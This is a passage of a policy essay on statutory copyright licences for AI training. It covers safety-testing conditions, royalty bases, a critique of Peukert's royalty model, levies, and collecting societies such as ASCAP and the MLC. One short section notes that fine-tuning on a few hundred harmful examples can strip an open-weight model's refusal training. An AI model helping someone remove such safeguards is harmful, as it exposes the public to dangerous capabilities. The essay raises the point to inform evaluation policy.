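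The strongest condition would limit release, so a developer whose model failed a test might have to fix it, keep the weights private or not release it at all. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred releases posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the state later rewrote the law to emphasise disclosure, as California's does. Only a regulator with the power to refuse a release could certify that a developer had met this condition.

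A public builder that kept its weights private would also have to pay to run the model for its users. Eight Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year, and a popular service would need many more. Worse, keeping the weights private might defeat the project's purpose, since many public builders exist to give others a model they can inspect and adapt.

### When a developer would accept

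A developer will take a conditional licence only if its other options are worse. It can make private deals, use the works without a licence and risk a lawsuit, or do without them. The value of each option to the developer is roughly:

- Statutory licence: value of the data − royalty − cost of meeting the conditions
- Private deals: value of the data it can buy − price
- Unlicensed use: value of the data − (probability of liability × damages)
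- Doing without: zero

The figures in the following example are invented, except for the public builder's compliance cost of $250,000, which is roughly the total for the first four conditions above. The frontier developer's compliance cost is much larger, mainly because outside evaluation delays a profitable release. Both developers face a 20% chance of liability. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

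| Option | Public builder | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 3 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 2.65 | 2,000 − 200 − 150 = 1,650 |
| Private deals | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1,500 − 250 = 1,250 |
| Unlicensed use | 3 − (20% × 20) = −1 | 2,000 − (20% × 1,500) = 1,700 |
| Doing without | 0 | 0 |

The public builder takes the licence. Its next-best option, private deals, is worth only $0.2 million, so it would still choose the licence if the conditions cost it up to $2.7 million. The frontier developer prefers to risk a lawsuit, because doing so is worth $50 million more to it than taking the licence.

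Without the safety conditions, the licence would be worth $1,800 million to the frontier developer, and it would accept. The data is worth the same to the developer with or without a licence, so it compares only the costs. It accepts if the royalty and the conditions together cost less than the $300 million it expects to lose in court. A $200 million royalty leaves at most $100 million for safety. Authors who want a higher royalty and regulators who want stricter tests are therefore competing for the same money, unless a legislature increases the damages or the courts make liability more likely. In this example, the developer would accept the licence with its safety conditions if the probability of liability were above about 23%.

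A frontier developer can also combine these options. Suppose it spends $100 million on deals with the owners most likely to sue, which halves its risk of liability to 10%, and uses everything else without permission. It ends up with 2,000 − 100 − 150 = $1,750 million, more than any option in the table. This resembles what large companies already do. According to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, AI firms have committed about $3 billion to news publishers, partly to reduce legal risk and partly to get material they could not otherwise obtain. That is less than 0.05% of the estimated $7 trillion cost of AI infrastructure over the same period. Companies that can avoid the largest lawsuits for so little money have little reason to accept safety tests in exchange for data.

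The calculation leaves out some things that would push a public builder further towards the licence. A university's lawyers may forbid any serious risk of a lawsuit, even if the expected loss is small. A court might also order a developer to withdraw its model, which a non-profit with only one model could not survive.

### Where training is already lawful

If the courts hold that training needs no permission, the probability of liability falls to zero. Using the works without a licence is then worth $3 million to the public builder and $2,000 million to the frontier developer. Both would reject the licence, because it would add a royalty and conditions in return for a right they already have, so the conditions would bind nobody. Cutting the royalty to zero would not help, since complying with the conditions would still cost something.

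Japan is already close to this position, and the United States and India could end up there if the early rulings in developers' favour survive. The same logic applies in the EU to works whose owners have not opted out. Developers may still be liable for using pirated copies or for models that reproduce long passages. But they can avoid piracy claims by buying books and reduce the risk of reproduction by filtering their models' output, so neither problem would drive them to accept a safety test.

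American universities face little risk from copyright lawsuits even while the law is unsettled. Owners of registered works can normally claim statutory damages of at least $750 for each work, which makes suits over large datasets dangerous. But a court cannot award these damages against a non-profit educational institution, library or archive for copying that it reasonably believed to be fair use. State universities are generally immune from all copyright damages, following a Supreme Court decision in 2020. An independent non-profit such as the Allen Institute might not qualify for either protection, so a statutory licence would be worth more to it than to the University of California.

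A licence could still attract public builders if it offered more than permission. Suppose it included clean files from a national library's newspaper collection, worth another $1 million to the builder in the example. The licence would then be worth 4 − 0.1 − 0.25 = $3.65 million, against $3 million for using only the works the builder could obtain itself. The builder would accept the safety conditions to get the files. A frontier developer could more easily buy a similar archive from publishers, so this incentive would work mainly on the developers the policy is meant to help. The conditions would depend on the library's control of the files, and a government could impose those conditions without changing copyright law.

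### What existing safety law leaves out

Frontier developers already have safety duties in several places. Those that breach the AI Act's rules on systemic risk face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that use similar definitions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center regards the three laws as parts of a single regime comparable to the AI Act, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audit.

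The White House added a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and executives of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

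A licence could add a heavier penalty than California's fines, which stop at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on computing. A developer that lost a statutory licence covering 100,000 registered works could face at least $75 million in statutory damages if it kept copying them and had no defence. The accord has no penalty, so a licence that required companies to keep the accord's promises would at least give them a financial reason to do so.

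However, legislators have usually avoided heavy penalties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators then cut the maximum fine in its successor from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Companies that fought those penalties would fight them again in a copyright bill, alongside rightsholders who oppose statutory licences.

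A federal licence would have an advantage over state law because its conditions would still apply if Congress overrode state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bill, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would override those laws for three years. States could not create such a licence themselves, because Congress has reserved this area of copyright for federal law.

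The licence could also cover developers that existing laws don't. California's law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest Apertus model was trained with about one-sixteenth of that number of operations, and GPT-NL with about one three-hundredth.

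Legislators left small models out because they seemed less dangerous, so this wider reach is less useful than it looks. GPT-NL struggles with Dutch general knowledge and is unlikely to give an expert much help with a weapon. A public developer training a model on specialised biological data would deserve closer attention, even if it used little computing power. A sensible licence would require a cheap screening test for every model, and an outside evaluation only when the results or the training data raised concerns.

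Governments fund most public AI developers, so it is easier to require safety testing as a condition of a grant or of time on a public supercomputer than through a licence. The Dutch government did not need a new copyright law to ask for a safety evaluation of GPT-NL. A testing condition in the licence would add most for developers that depend on charities or foreign funders, and for models that remain in use after the grant has ended.

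### Who would decide that a model is safe

Copyright offices and collecting societies have no expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would not need any if the licence were modelled on the American cable licence and required a certificate from a safety regulator. The copyright office would check that the certificate was still valid.

Finding a regulator that developers and authors would trust is harder. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A centre under political pressure might approve a favoured company's model, or delay a certificate for a university whose research had embarrassed the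 government.

Chan and colleagues similarly worried that a government might force their data trust to remove politically inconvenient facts from the training data. They suggested making the trust as independent as a central bank and funding it from its own royalties. The same protections would suit a safety certifier. The law could also list the harms that the tests may cover, set a deadline for each decision and let developers appeal to a court. Without these limits, a later government could add conditions about a model's political opinions and present them as safety requirements.

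Private auditors would be more independent of the government, but they would have a conflict of interest because the companies they test would pay them. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor for each developer and paying the fee from a common fund. Whoever does the testing, the statute should not specify the tests. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that transparency is the right place to start. A test of hacking ability that seemed demanding when Parliament passed the law might be useless two years later.

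### Authors' rights and public safety

A novelist might reasonably ask why the state should take away her right to keep her books out of training data in order to improve safety testing. She would lose that right for everyone's benefit and have no say over the tests. A frontier developer would also count the cost of testing against what it could pay her in royalties.

American courts have been wary of using copyright to enforce unrelated rules. The licence for the game *World of Warcraft* banned programs that played it automatically. In 2010 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that using such a program broke the licence but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or any other right that copyright protects. A private licence that required safety tests could run into the same problem.

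Congress could avoid it by writing the condition into the statute, as it did with the cable licence. But that would not resolve the novelist's complaint. It would be fairer to set the royalty without regard to the cost of testing and pay for a public developer's tests out of general taxation. Authors would then give up no income for the sake of safety, though they would still lose the right to refuse the use of their work.

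Some of the weaker conditions are more closely tied to authors' interests. A public summary of training data helps rightsholders find out whether a developer used their works. Outside evaluators testing a model for dangerous abilities could also check whether it reproduces books. Rightsholders would have good reason to support both, and might accept a safety condition as part of the same package.

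### The burden on small labs

Many testing costs do not fall in proportion to a developer's size. Meeting the first four conditions would cost $250,000, which is about 1.6% of GPT-NL's starting budget but negligible for a frontier developer. If the conditions were the same for everyone, a scheme meant to favour public developers could instead favour the companies with the largest compliance departments.

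CCIA makes a similar complaint about mandatory audits, saying they add inflexible costs without improving safety. It cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as letting developers use internal assessments instead, but the code allows this only in some cases and otherwise expects independent evaluation. CCIA is right about the cost, but its alternative would make a licence depend on developers' own reports. For a small public builder, it would be better to keep the independent evaluation and have someone else pay for it.

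A public testing service could keep a standard set of tests, run them on any qualifying model for free and publish the results, so that each university wouldn't have to build its own tests. Fifty evaluations a year at $200,000 each would cost $10 million, much less than the largest public AI grants. People could also compare the results across models, which is difficult when every developer chooses its own tests.

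Small labs would also need protection from delay. A company can keep its staff busy with other products while it waits for a certificate, but a university team on a two-year grant may break up. If the regulator raised no concern within 60 days, the developer could release a model that had passed the screening test. The deadline would put some pressure on the regulator to approve models it had not examined properly, so the regulator should be able to extend the period when the screening results looked worrying.

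### Models that anyone can alter

Most public developers release their weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. A short run on a few hundred harmful examples can undo much of the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. A certificate that the original model refuses to help with nerve agents therefore gives little assurance that retrained copies will also refuse.

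Evaluators can partly allow for this by removing the model's refusals before they test what it knows. If the altered model is no more useful to a poisoner than an ordinary search engine, releasing the weights adds little danger. If it is much more useful, the developer would have to keep the weights private or change the model.

A licence for training data could also act earlier, by controlling what the model learns. Chan and colleagues suggested that their trust should, where possible, keep data that poses safety risks apart from the main training set. A library supplying files under a statutory licence could likewise keep detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses separate and release them only to developers with a good reason and suitable security. Teaching a model something it never learned is generally harder than removing its refusal to answer, because someone has to find the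 missing material and train the model on it.

This method has drawbacks too. The same papers may help a university build a model for vaccine research, and a developer could often find them elsewhere on the web, so the method would work best for material held in only a few collections. The rules would also have to set out who is responsible for a model after its release. A public developer that met the licence conditions should keep its licence if someone else later alters the weights, and the duty to meet those conditions could pass to whoever altered the model and offered it to others.

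## Setting the royalty

A royalty is a rate applied to a base, such as revenue. The base matters most to a public developer that gives its model away, because it would owe nothing under a royalty on revenue. The rate matters more to everyone else, since it determines how much writers receive and how much the royalty adds to the price of AI services.

### Revenue, works, training runs or output

Suppose a university trains a model on 10 million works and offers it on a free website, where it produces 100 billion tokens a year. A company trains a model on 100 million works. The company's model earns $10 billion a year and produces a quadrillion tokens, ten thousand times as many as the university's. The table shows what each would owe under four royalty bases. Three of the rates are invented. The fourth, the charge per work, is the 2026 American rate for recording a song, which The Trichordist's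 *2027 Mechanical Royalty Rate Rises to 13.6 Cents* gives as 13.1 cents a copy.

| Royalty base | Rate | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1% | $0 | $100 million a year |
| Works used | 13.1 cents each | $1.31 million | $13.1 million |
| Training runs | $100,000 each | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Output | 10 cents per million tokens | $10,000 a year | $100 million a year |

A charge per work is hardest on the university, which would owe $1.31 million before anyone had used its model. That is about 8% of GPT-NL's starting budget. The university could cut the bill by leaving out works that each add little, but these would include obscure books and local newspapers whose contents a model can't learn from other sources. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the charge for a blog post should be the same as for a novel.

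A charge per training run works only if everyone agrees on what a run is. Researchers train many small models to find out how best to train a large one. DeepMind trained more than 400 to estimate the value of extra training data. At a royalty of $100,000 per run, these would have cost it over $40 million. A legislature could charge for computation instead. At $1,000 per 10²³ operations, GPT-NL would owe about $3,000, and a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would owe $1 million. But developers would also owe royalties for training on openly licensed text, unless the law allowed a deduction.

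GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, bases its royalty for AI music generators on both revenue and output. Under a licence introduced in September 2024, it asks providers for 30% of their net income from the system, according to GEMA's *Two components*. A provider that earns little or nothing still owes a minimum royalty, which depends on how much music its system produces. The terms apply to every provider on the German market, wherever it trained its model. In *AI and music*, GEMA rejects a single payment for training data as far too small compared with the revenue a model could later earn.

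GEMA's minimum would be a problem for a university that offered a free music generator, because the university's bill would grow as more people used it. If the university released the weights, it could not count the output, because other people would run the model on their own machines. A small fixed minimum, like the $1,000 a year per channel that American non-commercial webcasters pay, would be more predictable.

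Revenue is the best base for a public developer, but it is hard to define. If a company adds an AI assistant to office software that costs $20 a month, someone has to decide how much of the $20 comes from AI. A bank that uses a model to process loans may save millions and have no AI revenue. Banerjee (2026), writing for the consumer group CUTS International in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, criticises India's revenue royalty because AI often raises productivity instead of bringing in revenue. CCIA argues that a charge unrelated to the use of Indian works amounts to a digital services tax aimed mainly at American companies.

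Revenue is a poor measure of how much a developer uses copyrighted works. Counting the works used is not much better, because it ignores how much each contributed to the model. Revenue at least reflects what a developer can afford to pay, and companies already report it for tax. A legislature that wants to help public developers therefore has good reason to base the royalty on revenue despite this inaccuracy.

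No government has settled on a rate. Scaria points out that the Indian committee did not estimate how much its royalty would raise. A draft report by the German MEP Axel Voss proposed an interim fee of 5–7% of generative AI companies' global revenue, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*. According to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the resolution that Parliament adopted in March 2026 rejected a flat-rate licence. It asked the Commission to examine whether developers could pay for works they had already used where no licensing market existed. Open Future objects in *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* that the resolution does not settle who would pay, on what basis or how much.

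### Peukert's model

The economist Peukert (2025) tries to work out what the rate should be in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament. He compares a statutory licence with a licensing market and two kinds of free exception. He argues that copyright exists to encourage new works, so a royalty should pay for future works. Paying for old works does not change how many exist.

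His model begins with the value of AI to its users:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

A is the highest price anyone would pay for AI. D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how much the value of AI falls when some works are missing. The last term represents freshness. In each period a fraction λ of the stock goes out of date, so developers need λ × D new works to replace it. If creators produce D_f new works, then μ = D_f / (λ × D), capped at 1. The exponent m sets how much a shortage of new works reduces the value of AI.

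Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so the value of AI falls by almost 3% if owners withdraw 1% of works. With m set at 0.5, the value falls by 11% if creators produce 21.4% fewer new works than AI needs.

Next, the model works out how a royalty on revenue affects sales:

S = (A² / B) × κ(1 − κ)(1 − r) / (1 − κr)²

S is the total sales of AI services and r is the royalty rate, so 0.1 means 10%. B measures how quickly users drop out as the price rises. κ measures competition from 0 to 1, where a higher value means more competition and lower prices.

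To choose realistic numbers, Peukert used an experiment by Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, who offered Americans money to give up AI services. From it he derived values of about 404 for A and 834 for B. He then set κ at 0.988 so that the model's sales would match his estimate of actual American sales.

Without a royalty, AI costs $4.85 with these numbers. A royalty of 51% raises the price to $9.77, because companies pass almost all of the cost on to users. The number of users falls by only about 1%, since nearly all of them value AI at far more than $10. In the model, users therefore pay for new works, while AI companies' profits hardly change.

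The royalties go into a pool:

F = (1 − τ) × r × S

F is the money left for creators, and τ is the share spent on administration. Peukert sets τ at 10%, the average for the European collecting societies whose accounts he could find. The pool has to cover the extra cost of bringing the supply of new works back up to the level AI needs.

The best royalty rate is the lowest one that makes the pool large enough, which happens when μ reaches 1. Until then, a higher royalty pays for more new works and makes AI more valuable. After that, further increases only raise prices, pay creators more than the new works cost and add to administration.

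Since nobody knows exactly where that point is, Peukert advises regulators to set the rate slightly too high. In his model, setting it five percentage points above the best rate would cost society roughly $0.1 billion a year. Setting it five points below would cost about $4 billion, because creators would produce too few new works and the whole AI service would become less valuable.

### The results, and a royalty of half of sales

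Peukert adds up the gains to users, AI companies and creators, then subtracts the costs of administration and of new works. He presents the results as illustrations of how the model works, not as policy advice. The results cover the United States, where the experiment took place. He reports that consumers in six EU countries value a range of digital services at an average of 64% of the American level.

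| Policy | Total benefit per year | Creators' net income | Implied royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | $3 million | 51% of sales |
| Licensing market | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion | 97% of sales |
| Exception | $79.8 billion | None | None |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | None | None |

Moving from the licensing market to a statutory licence would gain users nearly $42 billion, but creators would lose almost all their net income, which is their royalties minus the cost of making the extra works. They would still receive about $2.2 billion in royalties, but would spend almost all of it on making them.

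Peukert's figures imply that the best royalty is about 51% of companies' sales, although he calls it "modest". Administration costs $243 million, which is 10% of the royalties, so companies must pay $2.43 billion. They keep about $2.3 billion after paying, so their total sales are a little over $4.7 billion. The royalty is modest only compared with the $97 billion that users gain from AI. Voss proposed 5–7% of revenue, and even GEMA asks for 30% of net income.

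The figures for the licensing market look even stranger. Administration costs of $3.8 billion imply royalties of $38 billion, and AI companies keep only $1.3 billion, so copyright owners take 97% of sales. The price of AI rises to more than $100, and about a quarter of users stop using it.

The published totals also appear to subtract administration costs twice, first when calculating creators' net income and again at the end. Counting them once gives about $99.0 billion for the statutory licence and $88.4 billion for the licensing market. This reduces the statutory licence's advantage from $14.2 billion to $10.6 billion but leaves the ranking unchanged.

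The statutory rate is high largely because the AI market was small. Peukert estimated American sales at $2.25 billion, based on OpenAI's global revenue of $12 billion and the assumptions that 15% of its users were American and that it had 80% of the market. AI companies earn far more now. If American sales were ten times as large and new works still cost $2.2 billion, a royalty of about 10% would pay for them. If sales reached $35–49 billion, Voss's 5–7% would be enough. But the cost may also have risen if AI has since taken more paid work from writers and artists.

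A public developer that sells its services at cost would have particular trouble with a rate as high as 51%. The model does not include the expense of running AI, which is large in practice. If a service costs $10 per user to run, a university would have to charge $20.41 to cover that expense and a 51% royalty. With a 10% royalty, it would have to charge only $11.11.

### The assumptions behind the ranking

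The $2.2 billion cost of new works is the weakest number in the model. Peukert measures the stock of works, D, in the same units as the price of AI, so D is also about 404. In each period, 1.5% of the stock goes out of date and creators produce 21.4% fewer works than AI needs, so the shortage is 404 × 0.015 × 0.214, or about 1.3 units. At $1.64 per unit, filling it costs about $2.1, which becomes $2.1 billion in the model, close to the published $2.2 billion.

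Peukert cites a music study for the fixed cost of producing a song, $1.14 in 2011, and adjusts it for inflation to get $1.64. No studio could record a song for that. The 1.5% is also a monthly rate, while the benefits of AI are annual. The result is therefore of very little use for estimating how much money writers, photographers and musicians need.

By Peukert's formulas, a statutory licence would become worse than a free exception if sustaining the flow of new works cost more than about $18 billion a year. Counting twelve months of new works instead of one would bring the cost to around $26 billion. The royalty needed to cover that cost would raise prices so much that users would be better off with fewer new works.

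The estimate that creators produce 21.4% less comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for anyone to use for free. When Unsplash released some of these pictures for commercial AI research, the photographers whose work it included uploaded less than others. Three other studies of image platforms also found declines, of about a fifth where they measured the size. Two of the three examined what happened when a platform allowed AI-generated images, which could have discouraged people for reasons other than AI training on their work.

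This is reasonable evidence that some people contribute less when their work trains AI, but much weaker evidence about novelists and journalists, who write for money, or about whether a royalty would change anyone's mind. Most of the Unsplash photographers had been giving their pictures away, so they may have objected to the use itself rather than to the lack of payment. Peukert accepts that creators have other motives and that publishers often keep much of the money, but he assumes in his model that the pool will lead creators to produce the missing works.

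The exception does badly because the model assumes AI needs a constant supply of new works. With m at 0.5, a 21.4% fall in new works cuts AI's total benefit by 21.4%. Peukert chose 0.5 by judgement rather than measurement. If m were about 0.05, the same fall would make AI only about 1% less valuable, and the exception would match the statutory licence. The right value surely varies with the material. Peukert cites evidence that click data used to recommend news loses half its value in 17 hours, while scientific papers stay useful for years. This suggests a higher royalty for recent news than for old books.

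The opt-out ranks last because small gaps in the data cause large losses in the model. Withdrawing only about 1.3% of works would explain the whole difference between $79.8 billion and $73.9 billion. Peukert estimated γ from how works in a collection of images were spread across subjects, and did not test how an AI model's performance changes when works are missing. Several of Apertus's developers did test this in their experiment with web pages, and found almost no loss of general knowledge when they excluded the sites that had opted out. An opt-out probably costs much less than Peukert's model suggests, at least for text.

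In Peukert's formulas, the licensing market does worse than the statutory licence because owners bargain for 97% of sales. If they accepted 51%, the two would do equally well. The difficulty of finding millions of owners has little to do with this result, although Peukert gives it as a main reason to expect licensing markets to fail. In his formulas, a royalty of just 5% would persuade practically every owner to take part. A more realistic model would probably have lower royalties and much less data, and it is hard to say which policy would do better.

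Peukert also argues that copyright and competition policy strengthen each other, because a royalty does more damage in a concentrated market. With κ at 0.5, a 51% royalty would drive away about a third of users. But the companies in that market would already be charging high prices and selling about $50 billion of services, so a 5% royalty would raise enough money and drive away only 2–3% of users. A regulator would avoid most of the harm by setting the royalty to raise a target amount instead of fixing a percentage.

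Gans (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, though he also assumes that developers can't negotiate with every owner. He weighs the harm to the original creators against how much their content improves AI, and finds that deciding cases after the content has been used, as American courts do under fair use, can be better for society than full copyright or none. Courts can distinguish between a use that destroys a newspaper's business and one that harms nobody, while developers pay for both under a statutory licence. But a university would have to find out in court whether its use was lawful, which is a serious drawback for a developer with little money.

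Peukert's argument for the lowest sufficient rate is more persuasive than his figures. A government that accepts his aim should set a royalty to pay for new works and check whether more of them appear. It could also let public developers use old material for little or nothing. Newspaper archives and out-of-print books would be among the most useful works to them, and a fee for these would not produce more of them. Authors could fairly reply, as Peukert himself points out, that income from old books often supports them while they write the next one.

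### Free access for research

Peukert would let non-commercial researchers use every work without paying. Their discoveries make later commercial services more valuable, so charging them now would reduce everyone's later gains. He adds three conditions: the research must contribute substantially to later products, policymakers must care enough about future benefits, and creators must eventually get paid.

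To meet the last condition, he proposes a reach-through levy, a charge on commercial products built from models or datasets that researchers made under free terms. A project that never leads to a product would owe nothing. BILETA, an association of British and Irish technology law teachers, similarly suggests letting developers copy works freely and applying a levy only once they exploit the results commercially.

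Peukert also mentions temporary embargoes and rules requiring fair and equal access to research results. An embargo would suit a public developer badly, because a model withheld from hospitals and businesses for two years would be out of date before they could use it. An equal-access rule would suit it much better, because a university that publishes its weights already gives everyone the same terms.

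If the royalty is a share of revenue, exempting free research would cost creators almost nothing, because a university that gives its model away would owe nothing anyway. The royalties would come from products that other people sell. An exemption would still spare the university the paperwork and protect it if the law later introduced a minimum fee or a charge per work.

### Charging companies that build on a public model

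Suppose the university releases its weights, and a start-up adapts the model to draft insurance letters. The start-up earns $2 million a year, so a 5% reach-through levy would cost it $100,000. The start-up would pay the levy as the seller, so the university would not have to track who used its model.

The start-up could easily avoid the levy by switching to a free model from an American company that trained under fair use and paid no royalty. On annual sales of $2 million, this would save $100,000 a year, probably more than the cost of switching. A levy only on products made from research models would therefore drive businesses away from public models, when it was meant to attract them.

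The solution is to charge every commercial AI service the same rate, whichever model it uses. The start-up would then choose the model that worked best. The reach-through levy would become part of a general deployment levy like Keller's, and creators would receive money from all AI services. A separate levy would raise more as research models' share of the market grew, but even if they supplied a fifth of the market, the levy would not apply to most of AI's revenue.

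An equal rate would also make it pointless for companies to route their training through universities. A frontier developer might otherwise pay a university to train a model under free research terms and then build a product on it. If the developer owed the same royalty on that product as on one it had trained itself, it would only postpone the payment. The European rule against giving influential companies preferential access to research would still be useful, because it stops a company from getting the results before everyone else.

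The levy needs a rule for products in which AI plays a small part. If a hospital system costs $50 million and includes a public model that summarises patients' notes, a 5% levy on the full price would be $2.5 million, and the supplier would probably remove the model. If the regulator attributed 4% of the price to the summaries, the levy would be 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. Companies would argue for a low percentage, so a regulator might prefer to set a few standard percentages for common products rather than make thousands of separate decisions.

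Developers may also combine models, either by merging their weights or by training a new model on text that older ones produced. If the start-up's product drew on three public models and the start-up owed 5% of the product's revenue for each, it would pay 15%. A single charge per product would prevent this. Traces of a public model could also remain in its successors for many years, so lawmakers would have to decide after how many generations a levy based on a model's origins should stop. A general levy also avoids that decision, because it doesn't depend on where a product's model came from.

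Some commercial uses would escape the levy. A large insurer could run the university's model on its own computers and save more than the start-up earns, yet pay nothing because it sells nothing that the levy covers. Charging for internal use would require inspectors to look for free software inside private companies, and would bring in little from most of them. Exempting internal use seems sensible, even though it favours companies large enough to run models themselves.

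The university may also want to earn money from the model. If it charged hospitals $500,000 a year to run the model for them, a levy on every sale would take $25,000. A better rule would exempt public developers' income up to a threshold, provided they spent it on maintaining the model. If the exemption had no limit, a university could compete with the start-up without paying the levy.

A reach-through levy could also help with safety, because the law could offer a discount to businesses that use certified models. A discount for the developer can't persuade it to test its model if it has no revenue and so owes no royalty. But if the start-up paid 3% instead of 5% for using a model with a current safety certificate, it would save $40,000 a year and have a reason to ask the university to get its model certified. The same discount should apply to certified models from companies, or it would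 in effect subsidise public developers. Creators would lose income unless taxpayers made up the difference, and the discount would be worth nothing in countries where the start-up could avoid the levy altogether.

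## Collecting and distributing the money

Once a regulator has set a royalty, someone has to collect it from developers and find the authors who are owed it. Composers faced the same difficulty more than a century ago, when there were too many songs and too many users for composers and users to deal with each other directly.

### ASCAP and the antitrust decrees

American composers gained the exclusive right to perform their music publicly for profit in 1897, but they could hardly use it because they couldn't monitor every restaurant and dance hall in the country. As the U.S. Supreme Court later explained, users were so numerous and most performances so fleeting that individual owners could neither negotiate with users nor catch those who didn't pay. In 1914 Victor Herbert and a few other composers founded ASCAP to license music and look for infringers on composers' behalf.

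ASCAP sold blanket licences to its whole repertoire, usually for a percentage of the user's revenue. It deducted its costs and divided the rest among its members.

By 1941 ASCAP's songs accounted for roughly 98% of music performances in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* (2000). Radio stations could not do without those songs, even if they disliked the price. The government sued, alleging that ASCAP sold only blanket licences, prevented members from licensing their own songs, refused licences to users who protested its fees, and let large publishers control how it divided the money. The government also sued BMI, a rival society that broadcasters had founded in 1939 to strengthen their bargaining position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Music Licensing* (2020).

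Both societies settled in 1941 by accepting consent decrees, which are court orders that the parties agree to instead of going to trial. ASCAP's first decree required it to grant licences on request, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive impact statements and proposed consent judgments* (2000). ASCAP also had to offer similar users the same terms and let members license their songs directly. Under a 1950 amendment, if ASCAP and an applicant can't agree on a fee within 60 days, the applicant can ask a federal court to set one, and ASCAP has to prove that its figure is reasonable. The applicant can use the music in the meantime.

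These rules achieve much of what a statutory licence does, although composers can still stay out of the society. Under a similar decree for AI, a university could start training while a court settled the price. The rule on equal terms would still allow the university a discount, because it and a frontier developer are not similar users.

A station that pays a fixed share of its revenue for a blanket licence saves nothing by replacing some of ASCAP's songs with other music. The decrees therefore also require ASCAP to offer broadcasters a licence whose fee depends on how many of their programmes contain its songs. A developer that trained mainly on openly licensed text would want the same option.

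However, the decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. They do not cover SESAC and Global Music Rights, two for-profit societies that admit songwriters by invitation and that radio stations have accused of abusing their market power. The Justice Department reviewed the decrees again in 2019 and left them unchanged in January 2021, according to NAB's *U.S. Government Decree of Music Licensing Consent Decrees End with No Action*. A legislature setting up a collecting body for AI would do better to write these duties into the statute, so that they also apply to any society founded later.

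### One payment through the Mechanical Licensing Collective

A streaming service can identify the recording a subscriber plays, but the royalty for the song belongs to its writers and their publishers, and one song may exist in dozens of recordings. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which runs the American blanket licence for streaming, has to work out which song the recording contains and who owns it.

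The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* gives the timetable. The service had to send its January data by mid-February if it wanted an invoice, or by mid-March if it calculated the bill itself. Payment was due in mid-March either way. Software compared the recording's details with a database of songs that had more than 52 million entries by the end of the year. Staff researched the recordings the software couldn't identify, and members could search those still unmatched and propose matches. On 16 April, 75 days after the end of January, the collective paid the owners it had found. If owners had claimed only half of a song, it paid that half and held the rest. It tries to match the remaining recordings again every month, because members keep registering songs.

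Services reported $943.5 million in royalties for 2025. The collective matched 84.5% of this money to songs in its database at the first attempt, and 88.6% by March 2026. Across its first five years, the match rate had reached 91.9%. Less money reaches copyright owners than is matched, because a song can be in the database without anyone having claimed it. The collective had been able to distribute only 80.9% of the 2025 royalties. The match rates are also shares of money, and hits earn most of the money, so obscure songs probably go unmatched far more often.

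Streaming services owed the collective $40.2 million towards its running costs for 2025, or 4.26% of reported royalties. They pay this on top of the royalties, so it costs songwriters nothing. Services have spent a quarter of a billion dollars on setting up and running the collective, according to DiMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026). This money pays for licensing one kind of work to about sixty services, in an industry that already gives songs and recordings standard identification numbers. A body that had to identify the owners of novels, photographs and web pages would almost certainly cost more.

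### Unmatched royalties

Unmatched royalties are money collected for works whose owners nobody can identify. When the collective opened, 20 streaming services gave it $424 million in unmatched royalties from earlier years, along with nine billion lines of data (Cantrell, 2021, *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs*). In return, the law limited the services' liability for past infringement. The total later fell to $397 million, mainly because the Copyright Royalty Board finalised the rates for some of those years. By June 2026, after five years of well-funded searching for owners, the collective had paid out $237 million, or about 60% of the total.

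The Artist Rights Alliance, which represents musicians, complained in 2021 that large publishers might claim part of the $424 million even though streaming services had already paid them in private settlements. A newspaper that has sold its archive to OpenAI could also collect twice under a statutory licence for training. The collective prevents double payment of current royalties by deducting songs covered by private deals from each service's bill, and an AI collecting body could do the same.

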